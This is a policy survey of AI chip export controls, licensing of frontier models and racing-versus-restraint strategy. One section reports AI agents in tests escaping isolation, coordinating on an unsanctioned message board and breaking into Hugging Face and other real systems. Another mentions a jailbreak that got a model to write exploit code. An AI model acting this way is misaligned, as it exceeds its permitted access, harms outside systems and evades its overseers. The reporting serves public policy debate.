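That conclusion doesn't follow, because a lag in months depends on how fast the whole field is moving. Suppose one country has five times as much computing power as another. If effective compute, which combines the number and speed of chips with gains in algorithms, grows *g*-fold a year in both countries, the country behind reaches the leader's present position after log 5 ÷ log *g* years.

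| Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay caused by a fivefold disadvantage |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 18 months |
| 6-fold | 11 months |
| 18-fold | 7 months |

Ho and colleagues estimate a sixfold gain from algorithms alone, and the 18-fold figure would add a threefold increase in chips. The disadvantage is the same in every row. If progress speeds up, the gap between models shrinks even though the controls work as well as before. This matters more to safety experts, who hope to gain time, than to security writers, because a fivefold advantage still gives the leader five times as many chips to run its models on.

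Many things besides the controls affect the gap. Distillation shortens it, as do algorithms that Chinese researchers invent or read about, chips bought before the rules tightened, and Huawei's own chips. Beijing's scrutiny of H200 purchases may have kept Chinese developers short of chips even when Washington was willing to allow the sales. Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing how good Chinese models would have been without them, and no country is a fair comparison.

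The behaviour of Chinese companies is somewhat better evidence. Reuters reported in November that they were trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad before Washington closed off access. They would have little reason to hurry if domestic chips were as good and as plentiful. So the controls do hinder them, but nobody has shown by how much.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that controls help China build its own chip industry. Chinese AI companies that can't buy from Nvidia must buy from Huawei, Cambricon and other domestic suppliers, which gives those suppliers customers and money for research. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026), an article for investors, argues that the controls may do more for these firms than subsidies could. Huang had long made a similar case, and said in April that conceding the Chinese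 market would be "a disservice to our country" (*Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, Technopolis News, 2026). Nvidia's financial interest in these sales doesn't make the argument wrong.

Supporters of the controls reply that China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before 2022, and that Beijing would favour its own suppliers even if Nvidia could sell freely. They also say controls on chipmaking machines limit what Huawei can produce. The near absence of H200 deliveries in July supports the first point, but the $2.4 billion of sales in the following months suggests that many buyers still preferred Nvidia when they could buy its chips.

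This objection is more serious for safety experts than for security writers. If China eventually makes its own advanced chips, the United States will at least have had a lead for some years. But foreign inspectors would have no factory records for those chips and would lose most of their ability to verify an agreement through the supply chain. Chipmaking equipment might still provide a partial check, because chip factories are hard to hide and depend on foreign machines.

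Another objection is that controls make China more hostile and less willing to cooperate on safety. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the bills in Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China showed in the 2025 exchange over subsidiaries and rare earths that it can retaliate effectively. Supporters of controls can reply that the exchange ended in a negotiated suspension, and that Trump and Xi kept meeting while chip controls were in force. This is weak evidence that hostility does no harm, because leaders can hold summits without agreeing to limit anything. Controls may also make the Chinese government feel besieged and put more resources into AI, though competition would give it a reason to do that anyway.

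China is also writing its own export controls. On 16 October 2026 it proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website, app or programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) notes that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

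The commerce ministry said that one aim of the draft was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. The draft may also give Beijing a restriction it could relax in return for chips. A security writer would probably see a rival protecting its technology, just as the United States protects its own. A safety expert could find the draft useful because it would give Beijing a legal means to keep the weights of a dangerous Chinese model from spreading abroad, which no American ban on open weights could do. The draft's simpler treatment of open-source exports suggests that China doesn't yet plan to use it that way.

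## Licensing of frontier models: what governments have done

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. The US government came closest in June 2026, when it used export law to demand a licence for two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. It dropped the demand after 18 days. Over the summer, AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems, and members of Congress proposed new ways to stop a dangerous model. Most of their proposals would not require developers to get a licence.

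### What a licence adds

A government can influence the release of a model in several ways without licensing it.

| Instrument | What the developer must do | What the government can do about a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nothing, unless it chooses to take part | Warn the developer |
| Reporting duty | Disclose test results, safety plans or incidents | Punish silence, but not stop the release |
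| Mandatory testing | Hand over the model before release | Publish the results and recommend changes |
| Liability | Pay for harm the model causes | Nothing until the harm has happened |
| Power to block or recall | Comply if officials object | Order the developer to stop |
| Licence | Get permission first | Withhold permission |

A licence requirement and a power to block differ in what happens when officials do nothing. Suppose five companies finish models in the same month and the agency has enough staff to examine two. If the law requires a licence, the other three companies have to wait to sell their models. If the agency has only a power to block, those models go on sale unexamined, and the public bears the risk.

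### The case for permission first

Safety experts who favour licensing are worried about harm that can't be undone. Once a model has helped someone release a pathogen, or its developer has published the weights, an order to withdraw it achieves little. Gladstone proposed its agency for the same reason. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique published by the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that a court judgment can't reverse a catastrophe, and that disclosing a warning doesn't stop a company from ignoring it. The institute is a security think tank, so this argument isn't confined to safety experts.

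Another weakness of liability is that a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, and delaying release to fix it would cost $1 billion in lost sales. The expected damage is $5 billion, so society should want the delay. But the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is only $0.5 billion and it does better by releasing the model without the fix. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, though no insurer could cover $5 trillion.

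### Delay, capture and the American lead

Security officials object mainly that the United States would lose its lead while companies waited for permission. In early December 2026 the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed model on sale. By that measure a 90-day review would use up nearly the whole lead, and a 30-day review about a third of it. But the measure includes only models the public can buy. A company can train its next model while officials examine the last one, and the armed forces could use a model during its review. The main harms from a delay are lost revenue and slower adoption by American businesses, which are real but smaller than the loss of a technical lead.

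China reviews AI products too. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck pointed out in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that China has required filings for generative AI services since 2023. China uses that system largely to control content, so it provides little evidence of how a safety licence would affect the race.

Opponents of regulation in the industry also warn of capture, in which the leading companies shape the rules to keep others out. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of this. Khan thinks compulsory audits and tests could hold start-ups back by adding costs just as they reach the frontier. Whether they did would depend on where the government set the threshold and who paid. A start-up that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested, and the government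 could pay for the tests.

Control over the tests is a more serious problem. OpenAI's 2 June blueprint would have the government's testing centre, CAISI, develop its methods with the companies, using measurements they supply. Khan warns that this would give the industry a large say in what counts as dangerous, whatever the law said. As remedies, Khan suggests published methods, independent checks and a public body with the final word.

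Nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control, or progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. An agency that had to license models on those grounds today would have to refuse everyone or approve models it couldn't assess. RAND's expert panel also ranked mandatory rules near the bottom, partly because of doubts about what Washington could run. A supporter of licensing can answer that an agency could begin with hacking and biological weapons, for which tests exist, and that developers will invent the other tests sooner if they can't sell a model without them.

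### Executive Order 14409

Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May 2026 but cancelled the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". He signed a revised version on 2 June.

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary system. They would develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would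 choose together. These partners would use the model to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the first outside partners get the model, so the public might wait longer. Several news reports incorrectly described it as a review before wider or public release. The system is narrower than most safety experts would want, because it wouldn't cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens.

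The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that Politico had called the cut to 30 days a victory for the industry. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought the victory was minor because the rest of the order had hardly changed. He said companies still feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory.

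Section 3(c) addresses that fear by stating that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Hogue-Spears argued that the president had little choice, because voluntary review was "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress". Even so, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order as a fundamental change from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. Cameron traced the rejected draft partly to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release publicly.

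### The June export directive

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. On 12 June the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version.

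Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department fairly often sends such letters to chip companies about specific Chinese customers, and doesn't publish them. Export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and this letter covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

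The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later said that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit.

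If that is right, the directive took very little away from attackers. But most of the technical account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in downplaying the problem, and the government didn't set out its own evidence.

A second letter on 26 June let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the department lifted all the controls on 30 June, after the company agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists early government access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary industry standard. The company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked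 the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests.

### Was the directive legal?

The law firm Mayer Brown raised several doubts about the Commerce Department's letter in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter relied partly on a 2018 law that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something else, such as equipment, but the letter didn't identify what Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was needed for. Although the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule had covered model weights, the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology.

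A customer who uses a model over the internet receives only its answers. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely isn't an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't already have it. The November rule on rented chips seems to avoid this problem because it requires a licence for supplying the chips, and shipping a chip abroad is clearly an export.

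The letter's other legal basis was a rule against helping military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' hacking abilities made such help a plausible risk, but found no precedent for applying the rule to every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Because the department withdrew the directive so soon, the courts may never settle these questions.

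### A licence by another name

When Lutnick announced the models' return, he said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which is how a licensing agency would describe its work. The terms of the return also suggest that export law was a convenient tool for a safety decision. The legal concern was foreigners' access, but foreigners got Fable 5 back on 1 July along with everyone else, and the main technical change was a safeguard that applied to all users. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that nobody had explained how Anthropic had met the department's concern about foreign nationals.

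In other ways the directive was more like a product recall. It came after release and applied to one company, and there was no published standard for what that company had to prove. Anthropic said it had spent thousands of hours before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others. The directive still came three days after the launch. Under a formal licence, officials would at least have needed a reason to revoke the company's approval.

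Review before release happened in June, but without legal force. Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers, at the government's request. The request came two weeks after officials had effectively shut down a competitor's product, so OpenAI had good reason to treat it as more than a suggestion. Section 3(c) of the executive order didn't prevent any of this, because it limits only what that section authorises, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing legal powers.

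In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) collected reactions from people who rarely agree. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme security hawkishness. He found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep the British from using an American model. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected the directive to drive Chinese-born researchers back to China. The security researcher Peter Girnus had less sympathy for Anthropic, because it had spent months describing its product as dangerous.

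Anthropic had itself proposed a similar power on 10 June, in a plan for a testing system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Under the plan, the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. After the letter arrived, Anthropic said it still wanted the government to have that power, but under a law with clear and transparent procedures. Ball speculated that people who fear an existential catastrophe might welcome the directive because it could slow AI development. It would be odd for them to do so, since the directive left Anthropic free to train a more capable model.

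Some people suspected a political motive. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed their use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Nobody has shown that this dispute led to the directive, but the suspicion is an argument against licensing. An administration can refuse a licence to punish a company it dislikes, and a company that needs approval for its next model will hesitate to criticise the government. Published standards and a right of appeal would reduce this danger, but the June letter came with no published standard.

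The episode is therefore poor evidence of how a statutory licence would work, though it suggests that officials without a licensing law will improvise when they are alarmed. Just Security similarly argued that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have only private, one-off directives to use.

### Would it count as restricting a release?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, that asked how soon something like the directive would happen. The survey closed just before the directive was issued. The median AI expert gave a 25 percent chance that the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release for safety reasons by 2028, a 50 percent chance by 2030 and a 75 percent chance by 2034. The median among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions,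 was also 50 percent by 2030.

These figures imply a fairly steady risk of a restriction. If there has been none by 2028, the chance of one in the next two years is one in three, or about 18 percent a year. For the four years after 2030, it is about 16 percent a year. That is between 1 and 2 percent in any given month. But the government suspended a frontier model two days after the survey closed.

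The institute decided the directive didn't count because Fable 5 was already on sale. That follows from the question's wording, but it excludes an action that affected far more people than a delay before launch would have. Some forecasters had expected a late date because governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may publish it. The directive fits their reasoning quite well, since officials acted only after the launch.

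GPT-5.6 is harder to classify, and the institute left the question open. The government affected the initial release for security reasons, but it did so by making a request, which OpenAI accepted. If a request counts, the event that experts gave a 50 percent chance of happening by 2030 happened within weeks. If only a binding order counts, it probably hasn't happened yet. The 50 percent figure is therefore ambiguous unless whoever cites it says which meaning they intend.

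### The break-ins and Congress

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a 2026 investigation, the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models had entered real systems during tests. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases.

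On 23 July a bipartisan group in the House proposed a "kill switch" law, which *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described as a response to the break-in. The law would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and other groups cited the summer's incidents in a letter to Senate leaders. They asked for binding government safety standards and compulsory independent audits as the minimum they would accept, but did not ask for licences.

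The change is clearest in the proposals of Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. Earlier in 2026 she co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards. In October she proposed federal standards backed by continuous testing and independent audits, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Her principles mention agents that escape from test environments. But the break-ins can't explain all of the government's actions, because the executive order and the export directive came before them.

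A licence to release a model wouldn't have prevented these break-ins, since they happened during testing. Preventing them would require a licence to train or run a model inside the company, or rules on how companies isolate their tests. The groups that wrote to the Senate asked for examination before deployment "both internally and externally", which comes closer to addressing such incidents. Careless compulsory testing could add to the risk, because testers have to let a model attempt dangerous things.

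### Which proposals amount to licensing

| Measure | Strongest power over a model | Licensing? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Early access, if the developer agrees | No |
| State laws in force or pending (California, New York, Illinois) | Penalties for breaking disclosure and safety duties | No |
| Great American AI Act, a House draft | Compulsory incident reports | No, on its best-known terms |
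| OpenAI's blueprint | A compulsory test that the developer may ignore | No |
| House "kill switch" bill | Emergency shutdown | No, a recall power |
| EU AI Act | Restriction of market access, and fines | No, a power to intervene |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Blocking the release of certain unsafe models | Close |
| Cantwell's principles | Binding standards, with penalties still undecided | Undecided |
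| Anthropic's plan | Blocking or reversing deployments that fail a test | Yes, if models must pass before release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Prohibition | No, a ban |

Of the proposals supported by negotiators from both parties, the Senate draft came closest to licensing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that developers would have a duty of care to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks, and that the government could block models it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. The duty would work much like a licence if every company had to supply that proof before release, but it would be a power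 to block if the secretary asked for proof only when worried.

The negotiators hadn't published a text by mid-September and disagreed about who should run the tests. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, thought guardrails for frontier models made sense, while Trump saw no role for Congress (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said the committee couldn't consider a bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

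The compulsory test in OpenAI's blueprint would have little force. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes, and the company could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan points out that this system would be weakest when the agency was busiest, and suggests that a missed deadline should bring a short extension instead of automatic permission. Khan also acknowledges a reason for OpenAI's design, that it prevents a single government censor from blocking a company's releases.

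Federal law could also remove existing rules. The House draft, Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would for three years override state laws on the development of AI models, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. California's SB 53 is already in force and includes penalties and whistleblower protections. If Congress set such laws aside before CAISI had working tests, developers would temporarily face fewer rules than they do now. Writing the replacements could take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyber incidents, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents it covers.

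The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes beyond licensing. Reason magazine reported in November 2026 that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Unlike a licensing scheme, a ban gives developers no way to proceed by showing that a model is safe enough. The bill had not become law by December, and Casar was by then calling a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

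The EU has the strongest powers in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This isn't licensing, because companies can still release a model without prior approval. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters who expected an early restriction saw these powers, under Article 93 of the AI Act, as the earliest plausible trigger for one.

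The summer's break-ins may be the first real test of them. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act has a research exemption that some lawyers argue covers the kind of test in which the agents escaped.

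## Racing or restraint: the strategic arguments

Some advisers want the United States to build the most advanced AI before China does. Others want both countries to slow down, and a few expect each country to sabotage the other's attempts to get ahead. They disagree mainly about whether the winner of a race could control what it had built, and whether rivals could verify that they were keeping their promises to each other. National-security professionals and safety experts appear on both sides. By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed in writing to talk about AI and to set up a channel for incidents, but not to limit AI development.

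### The case for racing

In the first recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. All 12 members approved the report, but they voted on all 32 recommendations together.

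The Commission recommended giving the government the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the federal purchasing system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. Despite the comparison with the atomic bomb project, both steps would support private companies rather than create a government laboratory. The recommendation sets no safety conditions.

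Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Written out in full, the argument for racing needs four premises:

1. Someone will build AGI soon, whatever the United States does.
2. The first country to build it gains a lasting advantage.
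3. The world would be worse off if that country were China.
4. The United States can get there first and control what it builds.

The claim that the leader would gain a lasting advantage usually depends on AI automating AI research. If the leader reaches that point three months before its rival, and research then runs ten times faster, the leader makes 30 months of progress at the old pace in those three months. But the rival speeds up too when it reaches the same point, and it is still only three months behind. The advantage therefore lasts only if the leader uses its three months to do something the rival can't undo, such as disabling the rival's data centres or building a weapon the rival can't counter. Jim Mitre of RAND thought such a weapon was possible, but he also thought that adopting AI well might matter more than inventing it first.

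### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Supporters of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument and then disputes it. The paper argues that racing makes several kinds of disaster more likely, may bring smaller benefits than its supporters think, and encourages opponents to race as well.

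The rankings below illustrate the disagreement by showing how one country might order the four possible outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | If winning a race is also dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 1 | 1 |

With the rankings in the middle column, racing is always the better choice. The right-hand column swaps only the top two outcomes, because a country that races alone might still lose control of its AI. With those rankings, a country should hold back if it expects its rival to do the same and race otherwise, so inspections and reliable information become very valuable.

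Some safety experts would also swap the bottom two outcomes, because they think a close race is the most dangerous situation. With that ranking, a country should hold back even if its rival races. Few security professionals would accept this, since it means letting China win.

### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how a race can endanger everyone, including the winner. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.7, the chance is 30 percent.

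Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins without a disaster, the losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a measure of how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and each has an enmity of 0.8. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the trailing team can overtake it by cutting its safety to just under 0.3. Winning that way is worth about 0.3 to the trailing team, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1, so the trailing team takes the risk.

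The leader can anticipate this and has to cut its own safety to 0.25, where overtaking is no longer worthwhile. The second team would then have to drop its safety to 0.05 to win, and winning at that level is worth no more to it than losing. The more capable team still wins, but with a 75 percent chance of disaster.

In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

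| Lead | Enmity | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

Both sides can use these numbers, because the effect of a national project depends heavily on how the rival reacts. If a Manhattan Project for AI doubled the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4, the chance of disaster would fall from 75 to 50 percent. But if China restored the old gap with its own project, and the contest raised enmity to 1, the chance would rise to 80 percent.

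The leader in the model only wants to win, so it gives up as much of its lead as it can for safety. A government that wanted to finish well ahead would give up less, so its lead would reduce the risk less. If it had a lead of 0.4 but kept half of it in reserve, it would have only 0.2 to use for safety, and the chance of disaster would be 75 percent instead of 50.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk of disaster when teams' capabilities are random. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, the risk is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Halving the enmity cuts the two-team risk to 42 percent. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk also falls from 67 to 50 percent if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, because a team that knows it is just behind has a strong reason to gamble.

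These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how much a given amount of safety slows development or how to measure enmity between countries. Each team also makes only one choice and can't negotiate.

### What later models and an experiment add

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added an agreement under which the winning company gives part of its profits to good causes. This makes losing less bad, so it has the same effect as lowering enmity. If the winner pledged half its profits, and the companies valued those gifts as much as winning, an enmity of 0.8 would have the same effect as 0.4. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster would fall from 75 to 50 percent. A treaty to share the benefits of AI could do something similar for countries, though each would have to believe that the winner would keep its word.

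*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. When the danger is low, they race, and they can't sustain a joint slowdown from a tied position. Greater danger, faster progress in safety research and more patience all favour slowing down. By contrast, the players in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) race however large the catastrophe would be. One possible explanation is that a country that expects its rival to go ahead anyway faces the catastrophe whether or not it races. The danger then gives it no reason to stop, so its choice depends more on its beliefs about the rival than on its beliefs about the danger.

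The models also differ on secrecy. In the 2013 model, the race is safer when rivals know less about each other. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes newer work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. Both results can be true, because rivals that know little about each other may have less reason to take risks but can't easily check whether the other is keeping a promise to slow down.

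A little evidence comes from experiments with people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payments, but also built up a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Attitudes to risk didn't fully explain the unsafe choices, because early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind also mattered. However, each participant's risk affected only that participant, whereas a loss of control over AI could harm everyone, and volunteers playing for small sums don't face the same pressures as governments.

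### Restraint and MIRI's four scenarios

Advocates of restraint accept that AGI could be extremely powerful but deny that anyone knows how to control it. If control is unsolved, the first country to build AGI is also the first to face the danger. A race makes this worse because it rewards the developers who take the fewest precautions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The paper also argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

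Barnett and Scher compare four ways the world could respond to advanced AI. In "Off Switch and Halt", states build the means to monitor and stop dangerous development, then use them until researchers can justify resuming. In "US National Project", the American government races for worldwide control of AI. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with private companies in charge and little regulation. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries slow each other's projects by threatening to interfere with them.

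| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Harmful lock-in means bad values or institutions become permanent, for example under a stable worldwide dictatorship. Barnett and Scher rate this risk as medium under a halt, even though a halt is the scenario they prefer. They also concede that a halt would be hard to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and isn't a complete strategy. A halt could last for decades while researchers learned how to make AI safe.

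The low ratings for a halt seem to assume that states have agreed to it and can enforce it. A halt that one country secretly broke could be more dangerous than an open race, because that country might win without anyone watching. Supporters of racing therefore focus on enforcement. They doubt that China would comply, or that inspectors could find every hidden data centre, especially as developers learn to train good models with fewer chips.

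Barnett and Scher reply that building an off switch doesn't commit anyone to using it. Governments could also use the switch against terrorists or during an emergency, so even people who doubt that AI will escape human control have reasons to want one. This is a good argument for the monitoring equipment but a weaker one for the halt itself. Chip controls are similarly flexible, since a government can use them to win a race or to help stop one.

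### Deterrence through sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, because a rival that succeeded could dominate them and one that lost control could endanger everyone. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt chaired the 2021 National Security Commission on AI, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a data company with military contracts.

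Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that no major power would make an all-out bid for superintelligence, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival state could begin by spying on the project and secretly tampering with its training runs. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks and eventually bomb the data centres. The three opposed a Manhattan Project for AI because such a large and visible programme would provoke sabotage. Their strategy also included keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and making more chips at home.

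One of Barnett and Scher's main concerns is that this arrangement is stable only while countries can see and damage each other's projects. They probably can while frontier training needs thousands of chips in large buildings, but that could change. Security at AI projects would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival states look inside and interfere. Many advisers in both groups want the highest level of security for model weights, which is designed to stop those states and would weaken deterrence if it worked.

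Critics also question the comparison with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually, so a state may not know when its rival has gone too far. It could act too early and risk war over an ordinary commercial model, or wait so long that sabotage may no longer work. Another difference is that mutual assured destruction deters an attack by threatening retaliation afterwards, whereas MAIM depends on stopping a project in time.

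In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never needed perfect information, and that states can learn much from spies, hacked messages and the data centres themselves. They suggested that states could draw the line at AI systems that carry out AI research without people. They also argued that states will have a motive for sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so governments should try to make the situation less dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* had already proposed ways to do this, including building data centres far from cities and telling rivals in advance how a state would respond.

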